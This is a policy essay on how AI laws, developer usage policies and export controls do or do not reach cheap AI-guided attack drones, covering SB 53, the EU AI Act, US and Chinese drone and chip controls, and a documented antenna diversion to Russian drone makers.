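A start-up with three programmers can ask a large model to write and debug much of the code around its detector. A law that made developers assess and limit such help would affect cheap weapons indirectly, but SB 53 does not do this, and the federal tests concern hacking. SB 53's list of catastrophic risks includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an armed drone is none of these. The list also includes a frontier model that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a human had done it, but the model aboard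 the drone is not a frontier model, and a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy in war does not commit murder.

A stricter law would be hard to apply because the code that keeps a moving lorry in the middle of a picture is much the same as the code that keeps a cyclist there for a film crew. A developer who saw only the request would often be unable to tell whether it was for a weapon or for filming.

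Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, looks like a more promising basis for regulation because lawyers already treat it as a loophole. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the computing needed by up to about ten times. They recommend that regulators account for this saving when they calculate whether a model has crossed the threshold. The adjustment could push a model just under the threshold over it. For the detector in the illustration, it would raise the official figure from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18, and the US threshold would still be more than 30 million times that.

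New York's original RAISE bill covered certain "distilled" models if they cost $5 million or more, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law*. The amended law has no such clause, but even the original clause would not have covered a detector that one graphics card can train in a working day.

The EU's guidelines are nominally broader. Technology's Legal Edge reports that a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose. A compressed chatbot on a drone's computer might therefore qualify if not for the military exclusion. A detector trained on pictures labelled by a large model is a harder case for a regulator, because it is not obviously a "variant" of that model and lacks the generality the definition requires.

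Rules for frontier developers are weakest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. A firm can retrain a published vision model on its own pictures without telling the original developer. In California, releasing the files of a frontier model counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a report. But vision models small enough for a drone are far below the threshold for a frontier model, and a report would not show the developer what happened after the download. Puri warns that monitoring can even push misuse toward open-weight models. When OpenAI closes accounts used for cyberattacks, models that run offline become more attractive to the next attacker.

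### What developers forbid their customers

AI companies also set their own rules in usage policies that customers accept when they buy access. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require each model's report to list its "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses", so the public can see whether a developer forbids work on weapons. Neither law requires developers to forbid it.

In February 2026, a dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publicly raised the question of how much such a policy can achieve. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons.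 He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and did not permanently rule out fully autonomous ones. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

Even if every developer adopted Anthropic's two restrictions and every government respected them, the restrictions would have little effect on the weapons described here. Amodei's statement accepted the kind of drone that uses terminal guidance. A drone that picks its own targets would fall under the restriction if Claude chose the targets, but its maker can use a small detector on a Jetson and needs no contract with Anthropic. The policy would matter more for military systems that depend on a large model, for instance to sift intelligence and suggest where to send the drones.

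A developer can enforce a usage policy only where it can monitor use or cut it off, as it can when a model runs on its own servers. Anthropic's dispute with a state customer showed that such a customer may punish a company for keeping its restrictions. A small supplier with one big buyer would find that much harder to withstand than Anthropic did.

### Size and the military exclusion

Cheap weapons fall outside these laws for two separate reasons. The first is the size requirement, along with the generality requirement that comes with it. The second is the exclusion of military use. The two are easy to confuse because both apply to a drone detector, but a legislator could remove either one without changing the other.

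Suppose the Commission cut the compute threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act to 10^17 floating-point operations, which it can do without a new law, and legislators dropped the requirement of generality. A guidance module like the TFL-1 would then probably meet Article 51's criteria. But its maker sells it to army brigades, and the Act does not apply to exclusively military systems. Moving production from Ukraine to Poland, as some drone makers may do, would bring the firm into the EU without bringing its weapon under the Act. A model that exists only inside an exempt weapon would probably be exempt too, though a court might have to decide, because the exclusion covers AI "systems" and Article 51 covers "models".

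If legislators deleted the military exclusion but left the threshold alone, the detector would still be about 30 million times too small for Article 51, and it would still not be general-purpose. The change would matter only for other chapters of the Act, which classify AI systems of any size by what people use them for, such as hiring or policing. With the exclusion gone, legislators could add the selection of military targets to those uses.

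California's SB 53, by contrast, misses these weapons almost entirely because of its size thresholds. It has no general exclusion for weapons, and its exception for lawful federal activity would not cover a sale to Ukraine's army. If California cut its compute threshold to 10^17 operations and dropped the generality test, a drone firm within its jurisdiction would have to publish reports on its models. It would also have to report any "loss of control" that killed or injured someone, which might include a drone whose software steered it to the wrong target. The firm would almost certainly escape the duty to plan for catastrophic risks, which starts at $500 million of revenue. By KSE Institute's figures, the average Ukrainian drone maker's output in 2025 was worth no more than about $42 million.

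The EU excluded military systems from the AI Act partly for constitutional reasons. The Act's *Recital 24*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes public international law, which governs defence policy, as "the more appropriate legal framework" for such systems. Similarly, Gupta and Reddie prefer the law of war to compute thresholds because a weapons review, a state's legal check on a new weapon before adoption, considers the weapon's effects and foreseeable use. However, the duty to review falls on the state. A ten-person integrator doesn't have to carry out its own review, and if its government reviews a weapon badly, the AI Act provides no second check.

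The exclusion also depends on how a product is used, whatever its origin. Under the rest of the recital, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when someone uses it for military ones, with or without modification. A traffic-camera detector would leave the Act's scope when a brigade installed it in a drone. The boundary is less clear for police and border guards, because the exclusion covers national security but not public security in general. The two are hard to separate in practice, according to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law. A detector that is exempt in an army's FPV drone could therefore come under the Act in a border guard's camera drone, even on the same board.

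## Export controls on drones, parts and AI software

Export controls suit cheap weapons better than the laws on frontier developers do, for two reasons. First, they apply to a product whatever the size of the firm that sells it. A government lists goods, software and know-how that nobody may send abroad without a licence, and a ten-person workshop has to follow the same rules as Nvidia. Second, military use is usually the reason for an export control, whereas it takes a product out of the EU AI Act.

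The main limit of export controls is that they apply only when something leaves the country. They don't cover a Ukrainian firm's sale of guidance modules to a Ukrainian brigade, or a Russian factory's deliveries to the Russian army. Other governments can restrict these makers only by controlling the complete drones, parts and software that the makers import.

### Control lists and catch-all controls

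A control list sets out the items that need an export licence, defined by technical parameters. Exporters check their product against the list and apply for a licence if it matches an entry. Officials then consider the destination, the buyer and the stated use before they approve or refuse. Governments usually keep a munitions list for goods designed for military use and a separate list for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A battle tank needs a licence whoever buys it, while a thermal camera needs one only if its performance exceeds the figures in the dual-use list.

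Parameters make the law predictable, because an exporter can measure how long a drone flies without knowing anything about the customer. But they leave out items just below the threshold. Governments cover part of that gap with catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items depending on who will use them or for what. According to Kolja Brockmann, who studies arms and dual-use trade at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), these controls usually cover items meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and items for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

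Russia is under no such embargo, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it can veto one. A catch-all control in this form would therefore not cover a motor or an AI model bound for a Russian drone factory. The United States, the European Union and their allies rely on their own sanctions instead. American law has further tools, including the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. Cremean (2026) groups these tools with the catch-all rules.

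All these controls on users depend on what the seller knows or ought to suspect. A reseller who believes that an order of 200 small computers is for a university robotics laboratory has no reason to apply for a licence. Diversion, in which a lawfully sold item reaches a forbidden user or is put to a forbidden use, may happen two or three sales later.

### The agreements behind the lists

Most national export control lists copy entries that governments have negotiated together. The broadest source is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that maintains a munitions list and a dual-use list. It is not a treaty, and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block an entry written to keep guidance software out of its drones. China, which makes most of the world's small drones, is not a member.

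The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries founded in 1987, tries to stop the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest category covers systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members have promised to refuse nearly all such exports. A milder category includes drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload.

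The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its parties to assess, before they approve an export of conventional arms, the risk that someone will use them for serious violations of humanitarian law or human rights. The treaty covers combat drones and missiles. It covers parts only if the export would let the buyer assemble a complete weapon, which a shipment of motors or small computers rarely does. Russia has not signed the treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

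### Which small drones the American list covers

Entry 9A012 on the American dual-use list covers non-military drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, as it stood in January, the drone also had to be able either to stay in the air for at least an hour, or to fly for between 30 minutes and an hour and remain stable in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots).

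A typical FPV drone runs out of battery well before 30 minutes, so a civilian one fell below the threshold. The DJI Mavic 3T, a Chinese camera drone that both armies have used, was close to it. *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, puts its flight time at around 30 minutes. The Hornet flies more than 100 kilometres, which would take about an hour at 100 kilometres an hour, so a civilian aircraft with the same performance would probably have been on the list. But its range might be only a third of the 300 kilometres at which missile controls begin. Even Russia's copies of the Shahed, which fly well over 300 kilometres, carry warheads far lighter than 500 kilograms and so fall outside the missile regime's strictest category.

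These comparisons hold only for civilian aircraft. The Hornet is a weapon, and American law puts weapons either on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers, or under 9A610, a separate entry for less sensitive military aircraft. Neither sets a minimum flight time, so an FPV drone that leaves the factory as a weapon needs a licence even if it can fly for only ten minutes. The parameters do not cover civilian drones that somebody arms after they cross the border, as the Islamic State did with shop-bought quadcopters, or the loose parts from which an integrator builds a new drone.

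Munitions controls also slow exports that a government wants to make. The Snake Island Institute reports that American reviews of munitions export licences typically take 40 to 45 days, and that in 2022 the rules effectively kept Ukraine from getting Western precision optics, navigation kits and encrypted radios. The State Department has since relaxed its approach and now reviews military drone exports under its rules for fighter aircraft instead of those for missiles, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Eased on Military Drones*.

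### The American easing of 2026

On 20 January 2026 the US Commerce Department eased export controls on civilian drones. Drones with less than an hour's endurance had needed a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The new rule let companies export them to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without one. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* lists Malta, Russia and Ukraine as the exceptions, so this part of the rule did not help Ukraine, the country with the greatest need for small drones.

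The department also let exporters send some drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more to close allies without an individual licence, provided the drone could not carry 500 kilograms that far. Exporters still had to notify the government and obtain a written statement from the buyer.

The department's reason was foreign availability: buyers could get equivalent products from other countries, so a licence requirement lost exporters sales without denying buyers anything. According to the rule's preamble in the Federal Register, abilities that once gave an army an advantage had become cheap consumer features, and controls had "not kept pace". The department expected the change to save 30 licence applications a year. Since Ukraine alone builds millions of drones, such a small number suggests that few of the drones in this war had ever passed through the American licensing system.

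A second rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, went further. In force since 13 August, it dropped the gust test and raised the flight-time threshold for national-security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Fox (2026), in *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, again gives foreign availability as the reason, saying the old thresholds covered drones that anyone could already buy on the world market.

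The August rule also tightened some controls. According to the law firm WSGR, entry 9A012 now includes drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for less than 30 minutes, which it did not cover before. Civilian FPV drones probably belong in this group, because their pilots steer by video, often from kilometres away. A seller can still send drones in this group to most countries without a licence, but not to Russia, Belarus, Iran or a few others. For sales that involve China, Iraq, Venezuela, Burma, Cambodia or Nicaragua, the seller has to make sure that the drones are not for a military user. The table shows the main changes for drones without specially controlled sensors.

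| Type of drone | Before January 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian, flown only within sight | Minimal controls | Minimal controls |
| Civilian, flown beyond sight for under 30 minutes | Outside 9A012, minimal controls | In 9A012; no licence for most countries, but checks for military users in six |
| Civilian, 30 minutes to 1 hour, stable in strong gusts | Licence for all but three countries | Same as the row above |
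| Civilian, 1 to 3 hours | Licence for all but three countries | Same as the row above |
| Civilian, 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries |
| Range of 300 km or more | Missile-technology licence for all but three countries | Missile-technology controls, with an exception for close allies if the drone cannot carry 500 kg that far |
| Designed or modified for military use | Military controls, whatever the endurance | Military controls, with a broader official reading of "military" |

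The broader reading in the last row could matter for onboard AI. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* reports the bureau's guidance on drones outside the Munitions List. Under that guidance, a maker that adds any feature for a military customer that a civilian version would not include, however minor, should check whether the drone belongs under 9A610. Software that recognises armoured vehicles looks like such a feature. Software that follows whatever object the pilot marks is harder to classify, because its maker could point to its ordinary civilian use in filming, and the guidance does not settle the question.

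The bureau kept strict controls on drones with short flight times that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors, because it feared that an adversary would buy a cheap drone just to remove the expensive equipment. This group does not include edge computers or AI models, although a buyer can unplug a computer at least as easily as a thermal camera. Leaving them out makes sense if the aim is to protect equipment that adversaries cannot buy elsewhere, since ordinary shops sell edge computers such as the Jetson and the Raspberry Pi.

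A RAND study from February 2026 reaches a similar view of foreign availability. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the study argues that the United States no longer has a monopoly on the technology, so strict controls could weaken US industry and push partners towards Chinese suppliers. The study also recommends more money and technical expertise for the Bureau of Industry and Security.

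For complete civilian drones, the argument is convincing. Tollast estimates that China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones, so most buyers refused by the United States would still have plenty of choice. It is less clear that easing controls will win many customers back. In 2022 the American Teal Golden Eagle cost $14,800 with its controller, while the Mavic 3T, whose thermal sensor has the same resolution but lower sensitivity, cost about $5,000. The argument also depends on Chinese sellers being willing to sell, and Ukrainian buyers have found that they sometimes are not.

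### China's controls on drones and parts

The first restriction came from DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, which suspended direct sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. Ukrainian volunteers turned to unofficial sellers, and the price they paid for a Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 by the middle of the year, according to the Snake Island Institute.

The Chinese government followed in June 2023 by banning exports to both countries of long-range drones weighing more than seven kilograms. In September it began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, radars, targeting lasers, radio equipment and civilian anti-drone systems, and in December it added lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

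Accounts differ on which parts China restricted in the next round of controls, which took effect on 1 September 2024. The Snake Island Institute and CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* both list flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras among the restricted parts. Reports of the official notice describe a much narrower list. Caixin's *China Adds Drone Components With Military Applications to Export Blacklist* (2024) mentions infrared, radar, laser, inertial and radio equipment that meets certain standards. Global Trade Alert's *Government adds one item to list of drone-related items under export control* counts a single new item, inertial measurement devices, which sense how an aircraft moves and turns. Zhang (2024), in *China to Tighten Drone Export Controls*, gives the engine threshold as 16 kilowatts of continuous power,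 which is about that of a small motorcycle and far more than an FPV drone's electric motors produce.

A catch-all control may explain part of the difference. Fan (2024), in *New guidelines set out for drone equipment exports*, reports that the same notice ended temporary controls on some consumer drones but banned exports of any unlisted civilian drone for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. This ban is broader than the usual catch-all control because it does not require a United Nations embargo. Fan describes it as covering drones, however, and does not mention parts. Ukrainian buyers may be describing what Chinese sellers and customs officers do in practice, which can be stricter than the published list. Since 1 December 2024, a general regulation on dual-use exports has given officials a broader legal basis than the drone notices alone (translated in CSET, *Regulation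 of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, 2024).

China's export controls affected Ukrainian drone makers. The Snake Island Institute polled 30 of them; 12 reported delayed deliveries from China, and seven reported problems with customs or logistics sanctions. By February 2024 some parts had tripled in price, and Chinese flight controllers had become extremely hard to get. The September 2024 controls hurt small workshops, which depend on parcel post, by limiting postal shipments of motors, cameras and radio modules. By mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items and attributed the increase to the cost and risk of export licences.

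Some buyers imported parts through other countries. Oleksiy Babenko, the head of Vyriy, told the Institute that this added only 1 to 2% to the price and that delay was the larger problem. Importing this way may since have become harder. dev.ua's *China restricts exports of key components for Ukrainian drones* cites the German broadcaster n-tv as saying that China stops shipments even to EU countries if it suspects the parts will end up in Ukraine. Yuriy Lomikovsky, a co-founder of a network of Ukrainian defence companies, said that China systematically blocked attempts to import through European partners.

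DroneLife (2026) describes Ukrainian companies that have replaced Chinese parts with motors and electronics they make themselves. This helps explain why China's share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell steeply between early 2024 and mid-2025, although some parts bought from EU suppliers may have originally come from China. Tollast found that certain non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as Chinese ones. Ukraine's tax rules also made replacement harder by exempting finished components from value added tax but not the magnets and other materials a Ukrainian factory needs to make them.

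Russian makers formally face the same Chinese restrictions, but Tollast describes tightening controls on Ukraine alongside a growing flow of drone components to Russia. Sanctioned Russian drone producers received Chinese parts and materials in 2023 and 2024, of which about $14.5 million worth went to companies that help make Shahed-type drones at Alabuga. RBC-Ukraine's *China halts Mavic drone sales* (2025) reports President Zelensky's complaint that Russians could buy the Mavic and Ukrainians could not. Zelensky is not a neutral source, but the trade figures also suggest unequal treatment.

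China has shown that a government can disrupt the supply of cheap drone parts if its country makes most of them and it is willing to interfere with ordinary trade. No Western government is in that position. China has applied its controls selectively, and not only in connection with Ukraine. In December 2024 it withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. When a control depends on one supplier's goodwill, other countries have little say over which army it restricts.

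### Antennas for farm machinery

An investigation that Nordsint published with The Insider in May 2026 shows how Chinese parts can reach a Russian weapons factory despite the rules. A reporter posed as a supplier to Russia's military drone producers and wrote to Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite-navigation antennas. The reporter wanted a type of jam-resistant antenna that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, needs to hit its target precisely.

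A sales representative replied from a personal email address and proposed signing the contract through a different company "because it's sensitive". That company, NavX, had existed only since July 2025. It issued an invoice of about $1.93 million for 200 antennas, priced from $7,176 to $15,934 each. Its representative wrote that NavX had to keep the business confidential because it was working with Alabuga.

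Nordsint then compared the seller's photographs with antennas from downed Russian drones. Some had the same model numbers, and one had an identical sticker. The Chinese text described the product as a navigation antenna for agricultural machinery. An earlier Harxon model from drone wreckage was labeled for use on grain combine harvesters. Nordsint infers that the labels were meant for Chinese customs, since few Russian officials could read them.

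Harxon denied the story in a letter to its business partners, saying the representative was not an employee and had acted alone. Nordsint had found the same man on Harxon's website, at a trade fair and on a sales platform that listed him as the company's overseas sales manager. China's embassy in Latvia said China never supplies lethal weapons to either side and strictly controls dual-use exports. The evidence that NavX was selling to the Russian military is strong. It is less certain that Harxon's managers approved the sales, and nothing in the correspondence shows that Chinese officials knew about them.

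Most Gerans fly to preset coordinates and do not select targets, so the case is evidence about enforcement, not onboard AI. The most expensive of these antennas costs more than twice as much as a complete Hornet and about 35 times as much as an FPV drone with terminal guidance. If customs officers miss a shipment of specialised parts at that price, they are unlikely to catch a parcel of small computers. The antenna seller had to use a false label, which an inspector could have exposed, whereas a trader who exports a Jetson can truthfully call it a computer.

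### When AI software needs a licence

Control lists treat AI models, algorithms and training data as either software or technology. In export law, "technology" means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Brockmann's analysis for SIPRI explains how an exporter can decide whether a particular file needs a licence.

Some entries on export control lists name software directly and give technical parameters for it. Other software is usually controlled if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Software that enables a specific function of a controlled weapon, for example, meets this test. States interpret the phrase differently, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

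Exporting technology needs a licence only if the information is "required" for a controlled item to reach or exceed the performance, characteristics or functions that put it on the list. General knowledge that helps an engineer but isn't required in this sense does not count. The Wassenaar definition of technology includes models, diagrams and technical data, which could cover a trained AI model or the pictures used to train it.

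Both kinds of control generally exempt software and information "in the public domain", software sold without restriction to the general public, and basic scientific research. A model that anyone can download therefore usually needs no licence, even if an army downloads it.

SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of a model's intended use at each stage of development. The basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it will rarely be "required" for any weapon, and raw pictures are little help either. The intended use becomes clearer as the developer selects and labels pictures and chooses which categories the model should recognise. Many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, which makes their models easier to classify than general ones.

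The American rule of August 2026 removed national-security controls from software for civilian drones that fly for less than three hours, but kept the checks for military users. WSGR notes that some drone software that previously needed almost no attention may now be on the control list. A small software firm that sells only to hobbyists might have to check its customers for the first time.

### Four products under the same tests

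Four products that a maker of guidance software might use or sell illustrate how much these tests cover. National authorities disagree about the tests, so the answers are only probable.

**An open-source object detector** is a small published model that finds people, cars and lorries in pictures. It does not meet the "specially designed" test because its developers did not design it for a weapon, and the public-domain exemption also covers it because anyone can download it. Its status does not change if an army puts it in a drone. Paid help with installing it can still need a licence as technical assistance, even though the file does not.

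If a firm retrains the same detector on military vehicles to steer its own attack drone, it has modified the software for use in a controlled weapon, and the new version probably needs a licence. If a university retrains it to count tanks in satellite pictures for a study of the war, the purpose is research, and it is much less clear whether the new version needs a licence. The two files could be almost identical. A customs officer who opened either one would see several million numbers. The officer would have to run the model on test pictures to learn what it recognises, and even that would not reveal its purpose.

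A firm that puts its retrained model online for anyone to download may bring it under the public-domain exemption from export controls. A government could argue that the upload was itself an unlicensed export, but by then people in other countries would have copies.

Zhousidun, the labelled data set of destroyer parts, has an obvious military purpose, since few civilian products need to tell one part of a destroyer from another. But as technology, it needs a licence only if it is "required" for the controlled function of a listed item, such as a missile that homes in on ships. An exporter could argue that it is not required, because a missile can find a ship by radar or because other photographs of the same destroyers would train the model equally well. If the data set is openly available, it would be exempt anyway. Since it originated in China, American or European export law would not have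 covered its first release.

RAND's study proposes more control over specialised military training data. ThinkTankWeekly lists a shift of regulatory attention from widespread hardware to this data among the study's recommendations, but *RAND’s message is bracing*, a ChatGPT-written summary posted by Pascal, describes it only as a possible option for the future. According to the summary, data on how to fly without satellite navigation or evade enemy fire has few civilian uses and rarely appears on the open market, so controlling it would burden few ordinary firms. Officials would first have to define military training data and then find a way to recognise models trained on it.

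Export licences would suit some training data better than others. Ukraine's combat footage is valuable and hard to imitate, and the state decides who may use it, so licensing its export would be practical. Licences would work badly for pictures of lorries or petrol stations, which are everywhere. Makers can also produce artificial training pictures in their own country, so that no data has to cross a border.

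**A finished guidance module**, a computer with a camera and targeting software sold for attack drones, is the easiest of the four to classify. The maker designed it for a weapon, it is not in the public domain, and it is a physical object that has to pass through customs. Large deliveries, such as Auterion's 33,000 modules for Ukraine, also leave contracts and shipping records. A module that follows any marked object is again the difficult case. If the hardware and software are exported separately, the customs officer sees only an ordinary computer, which is controlled under different rules.

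Export law therefore works best on the product that the largest and most visible firms sell, and has the least effect on the open-source detector that a small workshop is most likely to start from.

### Files that cross borders unseen

Software usually leaves a country as an intangible transfer, by email, download or shared online storage. A detector with three million numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up six megabytes, about as much as two phone photos. No parcel passes through customs, and SIPRI writes that authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits, in which experts examine a company's computers for evidence of past transfers.

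Such audits can work at a company with an export office, access controls and a record of who received which file. They are less useful at a start-up without proper accounts, and useless against a foreign group that has no office to inspect. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. A programmer in Warsaw who sends an updated model to a colleague in Kyiv has exported it in the legal sense. Under the American rules on "deemed exports" that Cremean discusses, a firm may also be exporting technology when it shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States.

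The law still has some effect on firms that want to obey it. A firm that breaks it can lose its export licence or be prosecuted, and a contract with an army gives the firm a strong reason to avoid both. But officials cannot stop a software transfer they don't see, and they usually learn of it only after somebody finds the software in a wrecked drone, if the memory is readable.

### What SIPRI would change

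SIPRI first proposes that governments state more clearly which uses of AI should trigger export controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. This would help with products sold openly for that purpose, but an exporter could describe a module as terminal guidance and supply the autonomous mode later as an update. To be effective, the rule would have to cover updates as well as the first sale.

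SIPRI also suggests that states publish guidance on when a model or data set counts as "required" or "specially designed". This is the easiest of its suggestions to carry out and needs no international agreement. Small firms without an export lawyer would benefit most, since they now have to guess how these terms apply. But guidance would not change what the law covers or remove the public-domain exemption.

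A more ambitious proposal is to add entries for particularly sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with parameters that make models and data easier to classify. Legislators can set limits for drones in terms of endurance or range, such as "three hours" or "300 kilometres", but it is hard to think of an equivalent number for a targeting model. Accuracy depends on the test pictures, and file size is a poor guide to what the model recognises. The list of objects in its training data might work better, but "lorry" would appear on the list for both a traffic camera and a weapon. Russia could also block the entries at Wassenaar, in which case the EU and like-minded states would have to adopt them on their own.

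Extending military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users is the proposal that best fits cheap weapons. These controls could cover an ordinary detector or motor without listing every detector and motor, and they would not depend on a United Nations embargo. China's 2024 notice and the American rule of August 2026 both contain versions of them for civilian drones. However, they rely on the exporter knowing the real buyer and reporting it honestly, a weakness that the antenna sale exposed.

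SIPRI does not suggest controls on every widely useful model or data set, because these would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. Anyone could therefore still send the published detector abroad, and a workshop that retrained it in its own country would have nothing to report to export authorities.

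## Export controls on small AI computers

A workshop that retrains a published detector exports nothing, but it needs a computer to run the detector. In Ukraine and Russia, that computer is usually imported. Unlike a file, it is a physical product with a maker, a model number and a price.

Two sets of American export rules could apply to small AI computers. The first restricts fast data-centre chips based on their speed, and small AI computers are too slow to be covered. The second blocks nearly all electronics from going to Russia, regardless of speed. It covers small AI computers, yet Ukrainian investigators keep finding them in Russian weapons.

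### Total processing power

The data-centre rule sorts chips by "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations (the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on). The formula includes bit length because chips can trade precision for speed. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often perform 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its score is 1,600 in both cases.

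Nvidia advertises the Jetson Orin Nano at up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

67 × 8 = 536.

The main threshold, which the Commerce Department set in October 2023, is 4,800, about nine times higher.

The Orin Nano's score of 536 is too high because Nvidia's figure of 67 counts sparsity, a shortcut for models in which a developer has set half the numbers to zero in a regular pattern. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, so it appears to work twice as fast. The American rule counts only dense operations, those done without the shortcut, which halves the score to 268, about one-eighteenth of the threshold.

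The table applies the same arithmetic to Nvidia's published figures for other chips.

| Nvidia product | Typical use | Score with sparsity | Score under the rule | Against 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | Small robots, teaching | 536 | 268 | 18 times below |
| Jetson AGX Orin | Larger robots | 2,200 | 1,100 | 4 times below |
| Jetson Thor (T5000) | Humanoid robots, vehicles | 8,280 | 4,140 | 14% below |
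| A800 | Data centres | 9,984 | 4,992 | 4% above |
| H200 | Data centres | 31,664 | 15,832 | 3 times above |

The Jetson Thor, which went on sale in August 2025, stays below the main threshold only because the rule doesn't count performance gains from sparsity. Lower thresholds, starting at 1,600, cover chips that pack a lot of performance into each square millimetre, but only if the maker designed or marketed them for data centres. Nvidia markets Thor for robots, so these thresholds don't apply to it. If they did, Thor's chip would have to be larger than about 700 square millimetres to avoid the strictest of them on density alone.

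The first Thor, at $3,499 for a developer kit, was too expensive for a cheap weapon, but later modules may not be. In July 2026 Nvidia announced two low-power Jetson modules with the same architecture to reach more parts of the robotics market, the Chinese news portal Sina reported in *英伟达完善物理AI硬件布局* (2026). A later Jetson could therefore come under export controls by crossing the 4,800 threshold, even if no U.S. official had decided to control robot computers.

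American officials are still mostly adjusting the rules for data centres. A rule of January 2026 allows them to consider sales to China of chips that score below 21,000. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says this "reopened a pathway" for the H200. The rule changed which applications can succeed but kept the 4,800 threshold. In November the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule to limit foreign countries' access to advanced chips through data centres elsewhere, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Drones that carry their own computers do not need this remote access.

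Chip designers can also design a chip to score just below a speed threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, a data-centre processor, specifically to meet the American limits for China (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It scores 2,368, just under one of the lower thresholds, 2,400. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 anyway and reversed that decision three months later, so a chip's score has not always determined whether Nvidia could sell it.

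### The Common High Priority List

Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has required a licence for nearly every computer, chip and circuit board bound for Russia, and its policy is to refuse most applications. The European Union, Britain and Japan have similar bans. Together the four drew up the Common High Priority List, which covers the goods that Russia's arms industry most needs and that customs officers and exporters should watch most closely. They chose many of the entries after examining wreckage from Ukraine.

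The list consists of 50 customs codes, the six-digit numbers that traders worldwide put on their declarations, and sets no performance thresholds. The top tier has four codes for integrated circuits, covering processors, memory chips, amplifiers and all others. Lower tiers include capacitors that cost a few cents, diodes, transistors, antennas, ball bearings and machine tools. The list also has a code for computer processing units, which would normally cover a single-board computer.

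Customs codes are easy to apply because an officer can read one on a form without knowing how many operations a chip performs. But they are crude, since the code for processors covers both the controller in a washing machine and the chip in a Jetson.

A seller who ships a Jetson to Moscow therefore breaks the law whatever the chip's score, and would still do so if the United States lowered the main threshold from 4,800 to 268. The lower threshold would change the legal status of shipments to Shenzhen, Dubai or Istanbul, where a first buyer can now receive a Jetson lawfully and then resell it.

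### From the shop to the weapon

The best-documented case is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a breakdown of its parts in June 2025. The drone carried a Jetson Orin module on a board from the Chinese company Leetop, and most of its other parts were also Chinese. The agency's account of how the V2U navigates and selects targets matches a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist's description, a month earlier, of a type of drone that was being launched 30 to 50 times a day.

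The same agency has reported a Jetson in the S-71M, an air-launched Russian missile. Ukrainian specialists have also found Raspberry Pi boards in Geran drones, and the New York Times photographed Jetsons from the drones that Russia tested at Zaporizhzhia.

These findings come from one side in the war, but a marked circuit board is fairly strong evidence because outsiders can compare it with the maker's own product, as Nvidia did for the Zaporizhzhia photographs. The board is weaker evidence of what the software does, since a Raspberry Pi in a Geran may only be handling video or communications.

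The Leetop board helps explain how the controls fail. Nvidia sells modules to distributors and to companies that build them into their own products. A Chinese company can buy a module, mount it on a carrier board and sell the result as an industrial computer. Each of those sales can be lawful, even if a later buyer illegally sends the product to Russia.

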